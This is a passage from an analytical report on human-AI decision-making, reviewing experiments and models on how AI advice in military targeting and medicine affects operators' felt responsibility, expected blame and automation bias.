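Military training may also affect the result. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) let participants give another person painful electric shocks in exchange for money. Participants sometimes chose freely and sometimes followed the experimenter's orders to give a shock or not. The 39 civilian students judged the delay to be shorter when they had chosen freely, while the 38 junior cadets gave similar estimates in both conditions. The cadets' sense of agency when choosing freely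 was weaker than the civilians', so orders could reduce it less.

A second study compared junior cadets, senior cadets and privates. Only the senior cadets, like civilians, had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely. The researchers suggest this may reflect the personal responsibility that comes with an officer's role. They compared different people instead of following the same ones through training, so the senior cadets might have been those suited to stay. But the junior cadets who stayed in the military had a weaker sense of agency than those who left, which counts against that explanation.

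The captain is a trained officer, but most of the evidence on AI advice comes from cadets, who may already feel less agency than she does. A recommendation is also weaker than an order, though it may feel like one if it comes from software her colonel has authorised.

### The Belgian drone experiments

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, showed 31 cadets a grid like a radar display, with groups of allied soldiers and sometimes an enemy. If a cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill nearby allies, with a probability of 10 to 50 per cent depending on their distance. Attacking was therefore better than waiting when 20 allies faced a 20 per cent risk, since four would die on average, but not when 30 allies faced a 30 per cent risk, since nine would.

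Each cadet worked with three levels of help. The lowest level only outlined the danger zone around the enemy. The next also showed the overall risk to allies on a coloured scale. The highest instead added a recommendation to attack or hold fire, favouring the option with lower expected losses. After each block of trials, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions. The average rating fell from 84.13 with the least help to 71.72 with the risk scale and 58.62 with the recommendation.

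The cadets felt less responsible with either the risk scale or the recommendation than at the lowest level. Both drops were statistically significant, but the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was not. The cadets felt less responsible once the machine had calculated the risk for them, even when it did not tell them what to do. Officers could also feel less responsible if their headquarters bought software only to assess risks.

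The cadets' decisions changed much less than their ratings. They chose the option with the lower expected losses 94.10 per cent of the time with the least help, 92.59 per cent with the risk scale and 95.84 per cent with the recommendation. Only the difference between the last two was significant, and the level of help did not significantly affect how often they attacked. Cadets could apparently feel much less responsible for decisions they would have made anyway.

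Intentional binding, an indirect measure, did not change with the level of help. This was unexpected, because an earlier flight-simulator experiment had found weaker binding at higher levels of automation. The researchers suggest that their three levels of help were too similar to affect binding. Binding was weaker in the hard cases, where an attack put allies at risk, than in the easy ones (about 119 milliseconds against 146). But the program may not have spread the three delays (200, 500 and 800 milliseconds) evenly between hard and easy cases, which could explain the difference. Every level of help had the same mix of delays, so uneven delays do not explain why help had no effect.

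The same team then tested advice that leaned in one direction, in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Scientific Reports, 2025). Cadets decided whether to attack without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. In the hard cases, their decisions shifted toward the advice. They also rated themselves less responsible with either AI than without one. If the captain reacted the same way, she would feel less responsible whether her software tended to urge strikes or restraint.

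This time, the indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the hard cases, the opposite of the earlier result, so it remains largely unclear how a hard case affects the sense of agency. The ratings were more consistent, falling with AI help in both experiments.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) added time pressure in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, giving 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. After each decision, participants saw an image of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt. The average rating was 69.11 with AI advice and 75.22 without it. Ratings averaged 70.82 with the 4-second limit and 73.26 with the 15-second limit. In the hard cases, the shorter limit lowered the average from 73.82 to 70.28.

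These shifts are small. AI advice lowered the rating by about 3 per cent of the 200-point scale, and time pressure lowered it by little more than 1 per cent. Even with AI, the average rating was high in the responsible half of the scale. The differences were statistically significant because the same people made many decisions under every condition, which lets researchers detect small but consistent changes.

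The drop in the 2023 experiment was about four times as large, possibly because the cadets rated a whole block at once, when the kind of help they had just received was the obvious thing to consider. The later participants rated each decision just after seeing its result, which may have drawn their attention to what they had done. No experiment has tested this explanation.

Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI, but their paper reports no effect of AI or time pressure on the share of attacks. Only the type of case had a reported effect, with participants attacking in 95.8 per cent of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 1.82 per cent where it was clearly wrong and 60.25 per cent of the hard ones. The AI's advice could still have changed individual decisions without changing the overall share, if it led some people to attack and others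 to hold fire. But the paper does not report how often participants agreed with the AI, so its suggestion that lower ratings may point to over-reliance remains a guess.

The time limits were also much shorter than the captain's four minutes and closer to the twenty seconds that Israeli officers described to journalists. Every participant played an operator, so the experiments did not measure how responsible a commander like the colonel feels after authorising the software.

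It is unclear why the ratings fall. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, describes a "diffusion of responsibility", in which people who share a task with others, or with a machine, feel less responsible for it. The ratings would also fall if people used the machine as a moral buffer. Both explanations treat the lower rating as a psychological effect, but a cadet who claims less responsibility might be accurately reporting that the machine did part of the work.

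### Calculating the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to calculate how much of a decision is due to the person. The two Tel Aviv University researchers ask how well an observer who knew the machine's output could predict what the person would do. If the output settled the matter every time, the person added nothing. For a machine that sorts objects into two classes, the formula is:

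Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the person's decision and Y is the machine's classification. The entropy H(X) measures, in bits, how uncertain the decision is. It is the sum of -p log₂ p over the possible decisions, where p is each decision's probability. Two equally likely decisions have an entropy of one bit, and a certain decision has an entropy of zero. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains when the observer knows the machine's classification, and it equals H(X,Y) - H(Y).

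Suppose the captain's software labels 50 buildings as command posts and 50 as family homes. She chooses to strike 50 of the 100, so H(X) is one bit. If she goes against the label in one case in ten, she leaves five labelled command posts alone and strikes five labelled homes. The remaining uncertainty is then -(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or 0.47 bits.

| What the captain does | Remaining uncertainty | Her share |
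|---|---|---|
| Always follows the label | 0 bits | 0% |
| Departs from it in one case in fifty | 0.14 bits | 14% |
| Departs from it in one case in ten | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| Ignores it | 1 bit | 100% |

The first captain has full authority over every strike but contributes nothing to the decisions. However, contributing a large share does not mean a captain has good judgment. One who tossed a coin for each building would score 100 per cent, because the software would have no influence on her.

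Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that detects and classifies targets but leaves the final decision to a person. They assumed a rational operator who knew how good the machine was, drew on separate information and weighed errors as its designers did. The operator's share of responsibility was below 20 per cent when the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and close to zero when it was more than three times as good. The share was 40 to 60 per cent when both were equally good and 60 to 80 per cent when both were equally poor.

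The operator's share of responsibility rises if the operator and the designers disagree about which errors matter most. An operator who considered civilian deaths much worse than the designers did would have reason to rely less on the machine, even if it recognised targets better than the operator.

In this model, an operator who must approve every strike has the same share of responsibility as one who can only stop a strike, provided they have the same information and time does not matter. Observers in the hospital triage experiment also treated these two roles alike, but they seemed to base their judgments on the nurse's power to intervene. Under the model, a person who has a veto but no useful information of her own can have almost no responsibility.

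The model describes an average over many decisions, not the single strike that an inquiry examines. A later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), addresses responsibility for past events, a major factor in determining legal liability and punishment.

### Predicted, measured and perceived contributions

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested a model of human responsibility on 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective ones tended to be longer. A red or green light showed the machine's classification. The task was harder for half the students, and every student used both a good machine and a poor one. The researchers compared the share of responsibility the model predicted for an ideal inspector, the share revealed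 by the students' choices, and the students' own ratings of their responsibility from 1 to 7.

| Student's accuracy | Machine's accuracy | Predicted share | Measured share | Student's rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction failed badly only for less accurate students with the good machine. They should have left almost everything to it, but they overestimated their own ability and contributed 46 per cent. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. The gap was much the same in a second experiment with 30 other students, who contributed 43 per cent against a predicted 12.

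Those students still gave themselves the lowest rating, so they noticed that they were contributing less than they would have with a poor machine. The ratings generally followed the measured shares closely. This suggests that a lower rating can fairly describe what a person contributed, and that a Belgian cadet who marked 59 instead of 84 was not necessarily avoiding responsibility. But the students' opinion of the machine influenced their ratings more than their measured contribution did, so a user might feel less responsible simply because a system has a good reputation.

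The students' ratings and the cadets' ratings measure slightly different things. Douer and Meyer averaged the students' answers to three questions about reliance, such as whether they had relied more on the machine than on their own abilities. None of these mentioned responsibility, but a separate question asked whether a human with the machine's help "remains responsible" for the classification. The less accurate students gave an average answer of 4.3 to that question for the good machine, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the answers suggest that people can think they contributed little and still hold a human responsible.

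### Feeling less responsible and still expecting blame

A small study of an Israeli cheese factory shows how much an operator's view can differ from his superiors'. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, looked at an alert that tells the operator a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. If the alert is wrong and he obeys it, cleaning fluid ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. If it is right and he leaves the control room to check, the delay costs about 750 shekels.

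Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. Even if the operator thinks the tank still has milk in it when an alert comes, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that it is empty. Checking would then cost about 748 shekels on average, compared with about 11 for obeying the alert. The best policy is always to obey, so the operator's calculated responsibility is zero.

The researchers asked five people at the factory to judge a worker who obeyed a false alert and ruined milk worth 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator thought the worker had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held him fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed with them. When the loss was smaller and the false alert more plausible, the supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held him only partly responsible.

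In another version, the worker doubted a true alert and went to check the tank. Most of the five thought he had acted correctly, but three still held him responsible for the delay. So he would have faced some criticism for either mistake, but more for obeying a false alert than for doubting a true one.

Five answers from one factory are anecdotal, as the researchers acknowledge, but the critics may have been right. The supervisor had filled that tank half an hour before the false alert, and said the worker could have called him. The model included only a walk to the tank, not an easy telephone call. The captain's unopened log is similar, because a calculation that left it out would understate what she could have contributed.

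The worker in the story also had reason to worry, even if he felt blameless. The factory did not fine operators for such mistakes, but the researchers noted that mistakes damaged an operator's reputation with management. Similarly, the captain could believe that the software had effectively chosen the target and still expect an inquiry to focus on her signature. *Owning what one did not make*, a paper on creative work with AI, also separates users' sense that they must answer for a work from the blame its audience assigns.

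The lower ratings in Belgium therefore don't show whether participants expected more blame, less, or the same amount. The researchers could find out by adding a second scale to the drone task, on which participants rate how severely a superior would treat them if the decision killed civilians. If AI advice lowered the first rating and left the second unchanged, operators would expect as much blame as before for decisions that felt less like their own.

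If so, an army that responds with harsher discipline could increase the captain's fear without making her feel that the decision was hers, and she might see any punishment as unfair. More time and a source of information independent of the software would give her a larger part in the decision, and so better grounds for feeling responsible.

An officer like Ramos, the Ranger platoon leader who took responsibility for an order that all his sources had supported, might also blame himself even if he expected no punishment, so a promise of leniency would do little for him.

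## How expected blame can push a user to follow or override advice

Fear of blame can push an officer to follow or override AI advice, depending on which mistake she expects her superiors to punish more. It can even lead her to follow advice she believes is probably wrong.

### The captain's threshold

A simple model shows how this could happen. Let p be the probability that the software's advice is right, after the captain has weighed everything she knows. Let F be what it costs her to follow wrong advice, and O what it costs her to override right advice. Correct decisions cost nothing. If she follows, she pays F only when the advice is wrong, so her expected cost is (1 - p) × F. If she overrides, she pays O only when the advice is right, so her expected cost is p × O. Following is cheaper when:

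p > F / (F + O)

The fraction on the right is her threshold, the confidence in the advice above which she does better to follow it.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, either mistake does 5 units of harm to the mission, and the captain measures the blame she expects in the same units.

| Blame she expects | F | O | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 2 for a wrong follow, 8 for a wrong override | 7 | 13 | 0.35 |
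| 8 for a wrong follow, 2 for a wrong override | 13 | 7 | 0.65 |
| 2 for a wrong follow, 8 for a wrong override, but only a quarter of wrong overrides come to light | 7 | 7 | 0.50 |

After reading the drone operator's log, the captain put the chance that the building was a command post at 0.69, and she would follow the software's advice to strike in every row. With a log entry that pointed more strongly to a family home, she put the chance at 0.43. She would then override the software if she expected no blame, but with the blame in the second row she would approve the strike, even though she thinks the building is probably a home.

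An operator who follows the software's advice only to avoid blame would not be showing automation bias, because she does not trust the software more than it deserves. Teaching her more about its errors would not help, since she already judges them correctly.

Blaming both mistakes equally does not always solve the problem, because heavy blame for both can obscure how much worse one is than the other. Suppose she counts killing a family as 15 and sparing a command post as 5. Her threshold is then 0.75, and at 0.69 she holds fire. If she also expects blame of 10 for either mistake, F becomes 25 and O becomes 15, so the threshold falls to 0.625 and she strikes.

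Nobody does this calculation in four minutes, and an officer may refuse to weigh her career against a family's lives at all. The model shows only which way blame would push someone who did weigh them.

### Logs, and advice to hold fire

Blame affects the captain only if she expects someone to discover her mistake. If she wrongly spares a command post, no one may ever find out. If she thinks only a quarter of wrong overrides are discovered, the expected blame for one falls from 8 to 2, and her threshold returns to 0.5, as in the last row of the table.

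Logging every override would upset that balance, because reviewers could compare each rejected recommendation with what happened later. If she expected them to find every wrong override, her threshold would drop back to 0.35. A rule meant to make officers careful would then make them more willing to strike on weak advice. Logging approvals as well would correct this only if reviewers looked equally hard for wrong strikes, but American inquiries have rarely sought out survivors.

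The effect also depends on what the software recommends. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the captain expects blame of 6 for killing civilians and 2 for letting an enemy escape, plus 4 in either case if she went against the software's advice.

| | Advice to strike | Advice to hold fire |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong follow | Kills a family: 5 + 6 = 11 | Spares a command post: 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Wrong override | Spares a command post: 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 | Kills a family: 5 + 6 + 4 = 15 |
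| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.32 |

When the system advises a strike, the officer's fear of killing civilians and her fear of contradicting the machine cancel out, so she would follow the advice if she thought it more likely right than wrong. When it advises holding fire, both fears push her to comply, and she would do so even if she thought the advice had only one chance in three of being right. In an army that blamed officers more for missed targets than for dead civilians, the two thresholds would be reversed.

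A log of overrides would mainly affect officers who reject advice to strike. It would make less difference to officers who reject advice to hold fire, since a strike leaves visible damage whether or not anyone logs the override.

People may also prefer acting to waiting, whatever blame they expect. In a study described in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 61 students imagined a nuclear plant where a computer and the gauges disagreed about whether to shut down the reactor. On a scale from -1 (always follow the gauges) to 1 (always follow the computer), their choices averaged 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and -0.38 when the gauges did. They tended to follow whichever source called for the shutdown.

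In a similar test about a car with a suspected engine fault, students preferred to stop when the neighbourhood was safe but not when it was dangerous. Personal risk therefore weakened the preference for acting. But shutting down a reactor and stopping a car are both cautious choices, while a strike is not, so these results do not show that an officer would lean towards firing.

### The machine as an excuse

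Software could also make a mistake easier to live with. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that computer interfaces encourage this moral buffering by distancing users from the consequences of their actions. Users may come to see the computer as a legitimate authority that made the decision. She imagined commanders telling themselves that they were "only following the recommendations of the automation".

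One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a hospital tool that estimates when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Its designers recommended it for consultation only. She worried that overworked staff would follow its recommendations by default and tell themselves that the computer had turned off the life support.

In the model, a buffer lowers F. Suppose the captain's own guilt makes up 2 of the 5 she assigns to a wrong strike, and the software relieves her of it. Her threshold falls from 0.5 to 3/8, or 0.375. At 0.43 she would approve the strike even if she expected no blame from anyone. Dobos and colleagues add that users can share the burden with the chain of command that authorised the system, so the colonel's approval could be part of the captain's buffer.

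Cummings did not test the idea herself but drew on older work, including Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. By her account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the person and 35 per cent when they could not. These results support the claim that distance matters, but the experiments did not involve advice from a machine.

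In Skitka's flight-simulation experiment, forty students had an automated aid that told them when to respond to gauges and map points. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more mistakes. The correlation was 0.44 for events they missed because the aid was silent and 0.66 for wrong instructions they followed. These are strong correlations for a questionnaire, but they do not show whether the attitude came before the mistakes, because students who had followed the aid all session might have been describing what had happened.

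The Belgian drone experiments are a reason for caution, because cadets who received a recommendation felt less responsible but made much the same decisions. The captain's superiors may also reject the excuse. If she expected them to, F would include their blame again, and the threshold would rise.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

Commanders who worry about moral buffers often want to hold users more accountable. They can hold users accountable for how a decision turned out (*outcome accountability*) or for how the user made it (*process accountability*), for example whether the user read the log and why they trusted the software. A captain who checked everything but was unlucky would do badly under outcome accountability and well under process accountability.

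Outcome accountability adds to F and O, so it can move the threshold in either direction. Process accountability penalises skipping a check, regardless of which mistake results. It doesn't change the threshold, but it gives the captain a better estimate of p.

She may need that push. When her threshold is 0.35, reading the log would not change her decision, because even the entry that lowers the chance of a command post to 0.43 leaves it above the threshold. An officer who fears blame for overriding therefore has little reason to look for evidence against the machine's advice.

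Most automation errors seem to happen because users don't check other sources of information. In Skitka's simulation, students knew that their gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. The aid gave six instructions that the gauges contradicted. On average, students followed 3.92 of these, and only one student followed none. They also missed an average of 2.44 of six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid.

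The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They thought that about 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when 94 per cent were. When Skitka gave other students both readings and told them how reliable each source was, they generally chose the more reliable one. She concluded that people follow wrong instructions because they fail to check, not because they look at the contrary evidence and discount it.

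Making people justify themselves can improve their performance. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) required participants in flight simulations to justify their strategies and outcomes. According to Cummings, these participants missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and performed better overall. The benefit came from being accountable for accuracy or for overall performance. The requirement covered both process (strategies) and outcomes, so the result does not show which part helped.

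Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested the same remedy on airline pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998), using simulated flights with similar traps. Accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked more and made fewer errors. Perhaps the pilots were already used to answering for their flying, so the experimenters' demand added little. Careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable, so the feeling may not have caused the checking.

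Instructions to users were less effective than accountability. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. She told some that they could verify the aid's instructions, some that they must, and others both that they must and what the two typical errors were.

| Training | Average number of wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
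| Must verify, and learned about the typical errors | 2.59 |

Only the last group did significantly better. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a difference, and none of the training reduced the number of events that students missed. A standing order to verify may therefore achieve little if nobody asks afterwards whether the officer obeyed it.

Most of these participants were students using a simple simulator, but experience would not necessarily protect an officer. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, found that both experts and novices monitor automation too little when they are busy, and that simple practice does not prevent this.

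In a more recent experiment, reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) gave 96 licensed physicians ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw ChatGPT's and could then revise their own. Before starting, three of the four groups read a statement about how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers.

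| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Shared equally | 49.6% |
| "Dynamic", with reminders when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they bore all the responsibility did not improve their accuracy. Those who shared responsibility seemed to be less accurate, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they were much worse at judging when they were right. Only the reminders given at moments of disagreement helped.

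Each group had only 24 physicians, and nobody faced a real penalty. Still, the result fits Skitka's account of automation errors as failures to check. Warning a captain at the start of a shift that she will be held responsible for everything may prevent fewer of these errors than showing her a question on her screen when the log and the software conflict.

### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

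The captain's threshold depends on whether people blame wrongly overriding advice more than wrongly following it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in medicine in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They gave a representative sample of American adults a scenario in which an AI system recommended either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose for a patient with ovarian cancer. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with higher ratings indicating less liability.

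Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and reported the results in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). The table gives the average ratings from the 1,356 American laypeople in the first survey and the 1,202 in the second.

| What the physician did | 2020 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the usual dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 |
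| Gave the usual dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Comparing physicians who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, physicians whose dose matched the advice were rated 1.22 points more reasonable than those who gave the same dose against it, whichever dose they gave. Giving the usual dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points. A physician who made a harmful choice against the AI's advice therefore looked clearly less reasonable than one who made the same choice with its support.

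By 2023, the AI's support reduced blame by only 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly stress that the pattern persisted, but the reduction was about a third of what it had been in the earlier survey. The two surveys differed in recruitment and question wording, so attitudes may have changed less than this drop suggests.

Physicians risked more by rejecting advice to give the usual dose than by rejecting advice to give an unusual one. In 2020, rejecting the usual dose lowered the physician's rating by 1.90 points, because the physician had departed from both the machine's advice and normal practice. Rejecting the unusual dose lowered it by 0.54 points, since the physician could still point to normal practice. In 2023, the drop for rejecting the unusual dose was no longer significant.

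Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German physicians to judge the case as court-appointed experts, whose opinions often decide such cases in Germany. The physicians were more lenient than the laypeople, but they too rated a physician who rejected standard advice as less reasonable than one who accepted it (5.31 versus 6.03).

Radiology shows the same asymmetry in a different kind of error. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. The radiologist's mistake was the same whether the AI had found the abnormality or missed it too. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025), 72.9 per cent sided with the patient in the brain bleed case when the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50.0 per cent when the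 AI had also missed it. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 65.2 per cent.

Jurors blamed the radiologist less when they knew about the AI's errors. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, some jurors were told how often scans it marked as clear actually showed a problem. The share siding with the patient then fell from half to about a third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

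A later study by much the same team, published in March 2026, changed the radiologist's routine. Mock jurors considered a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI finding (Penn State, *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). When the radiologist had looked at the scan only with the AI's result, 75 per cent found the radiologist at fault, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read the scan once before seeing the result and again afterwards (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*). The radiologist was wrong in both versions, so jurors were giving credit for the process. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether the routine would protect a radiologist when the AI misses something.

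These are reactions to short descriptions, without lawyers or opposing experts, and all the stories begin after the harm has happened. Tobia and colleagues point out that a physician's real risk also depends on how likely harm is, which is the role of p in the captain's model. A physician who is nearly certain that the advice is wrong should reject it, even if jurors would be harsher on wrongly rejecting advice.

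### How doctors respond

If doctors acted on what jurors think, they would follow orthodox AI advice more often than they thought right. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) builds this incentive into a formal model, in which a decision-maker is penalized more for errors that go against a recommendation. In its hiring example, a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the software had approved the candidate.

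There is little evidence that doctors behave this way. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a systematic review, found only three studies that explored malpractice and four that explored liability. Most physicians said they would rely on their own judgment or a colleague's if they disagreed with the AI. They may not know how jurors react, or they may care more about the patient than about a lawsuit. Their answers may also be biased, since few doctors would tell a researcher that they would defer to a machine to protect themselves.

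In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors worried about the consequences of both following and overriding an AI's advice. One psychiatrist thought that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient committed suicide, the doctor would still be blamed. Others feared legal trouble if their own assessment differed from the AI's. These interviews are unusual in recording what professionals expect to happen to people like themselves, but they do not show whether that expectation affected how they treated patients.

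Theory does not predict a single direction either. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models physicians together with the company that builds the software. At intermediate levels of liability, physicians use the AI too little because they fear liability. At high levels they use it too much, because liability also pushes the company to make the software more accurate, and physicians then rely on it more. In the captain's terms, p rises along with the blame. This effect depends on the company being under pressure to improve the software, which it might not be if officers took the blame for its errors.

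Real cases may soon provide better evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor.

### From hospitals to armed forces

The medical finding most likely to apply in a military headquarters is that rejecting an approved system's advice is harder to justify than following it. Laypeople in two countries and German physicians all judged that way when the advice matched standard practice. The physicians are the closest match to officers who review a colleague's strike, and they were lenient overall but still judged rejecting the advice more harshly than following it. A reviewing officer could be harsher on an override than they were, especially if the same headquarters had chosen the software, which would give the officer a stake that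 a juror lacks.

The captain also lacks the protection that a usual dose gives a doctor, because there is no comparable standard for what a reasonable officer would conclude about a two-storey building with heavy phone traffic. An army could create a similar standard by requiring officers to hold fire when recent human observation contradicts the software. Rejecting advice to strike would then resemble returning to the usual dose, and might bring her little blame.

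Other features of medicine do not carry over. According to the paper on the model of recommendations, an unnecessary medical test rarely leads to an outcry or a lawsuit. Doctors can therefore usually protect themselves by doing more, but an unnecessary strike kills people. Patients and their families also usually know who treated them and can sue, whereas the family in the captain's building would probably never learn her name. In the medical experiments, mistakes are always discovered, but the chance of discovery could be low for either of the captain's mistakes.

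The captain could more easily copy the radiologist's two readings. She could write down what she thinks the building is before the software shows its answer, then record whether she changed her mind. This would take perhaps twenty seconds of her four minutes. If inquiries judged officers as the mock jurors judged radiologists, the note would protect her most when she overrode advice that turned out to be right, and that would raise her threshold. The method would work only if she had some evidence of her own first.

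## What happens in experiments when military users receive machine advice

Researchers often have participants judge a case, receive a recommendation and then decide again, an order that might also protect an officer at an inquiry. These experiments, and some simpler ones, have produced conflicting results. West Point cadets rarely followed wrong advice, Australian cadets seemed to ignore it, and civilians on a simulated drone mission often gave up correct answers because a robot disagreed. None of the studies reports varying what participants expected to happen to them after a mistake.

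### Advice that users can check

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports an experiment with 236 West Point cadets, recruited in May 2025 from a compulsory international relations course. The cadets earned a few bonus points for finishing the survey, whatever they answered. They had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

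After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In the hardest rounds, the picture hid one of the three features completely. A message then gave an identification from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message also said either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that both were still under way. The identification was randomly right in some rounds and wrong in others. Cadets could then keep or change their answer. In a few rounds, they were told that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

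The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. These people came from a larger survey in the United States, Britain, France, Australia, Sweden, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
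| Changed their answer after receiving advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of the easy rounds compared | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

In easy rounds with wrong AI advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Neither group responded significantly differently to the algorithm than to the human analyst.

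The researchers conclude that both groups showed more "algorithm aversion" (rejecting correct advice) than automation bias. Their figures make this doubtful. The 236 cadets played five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 519 rounds. The comparison covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received correct advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The result for wrong advice is more reliable, because participants who already agreed with the advice could not switch to it.

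The experiment did not involve blame. When a cadet identified a friendly aircraft as an enemy, nobody was shot down, and the paper describes no review of individual answers.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (May 2026) reported a training effect based on this same paper, but the researchers did not train anyone. They compared cadets with outsiders who also differed in country, sex and skill at the task, and who had answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers write that they cannot prove that training made the difference. Michael Horowitz, a co-author, told Defense One that training "could be effective" and that the cadets were probably not representative of the average military. To test his suggestion, researchers would have to give the training to randomly chosen cadets and withhold it from others.

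*Labels on a gunner's screen.* *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Australian experiment with 81 officer cadets. Each cadet played a gunner who had to protect colleagues on foot, using a remote weapon controlled from a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint. In 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared carrying a rifle or a camera, or a gun or a phone. The cadet clicked to shoot or let the video play to the end.

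The order was to open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so carrying a weapon did not by itself make someone an enemy. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and half of the labels were wrong. Other clips had no labels.

Labels made no significant difference to whether the first 54 cadets decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 cadets, but the labels still made no significant difference. These cadets were right 72.2 per cent of the time with wrong labels, 69.4 per cent with correct labels and 66.7 per cent with none. Chance could easily produce this odd order among 27 people.

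Dobos and colleagues point out that they had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong. Many cadets also said they stopped trusting the software after its first visible mistake. Their distrust was reasonable, because a label that is wrong half the time gives no information about what a stranger is holding.

The cadets' own judgment was not always good either. The researchers' model estimates how likely cadets were to decide correctly when the footage was clear but a person in military clothing was wrongly labelled. The chance was about 94 per cent if the person held a rifle and 32 per cent if they held a camera. Cadets should have held fire when they saw the camera, so the model implies that most would have shot someone carrying one. The camera's unusual shape probably misled them. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nonetheless describe the cadets as hesitant to pull the trigger, which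 is hard to reconcile with that estimate.

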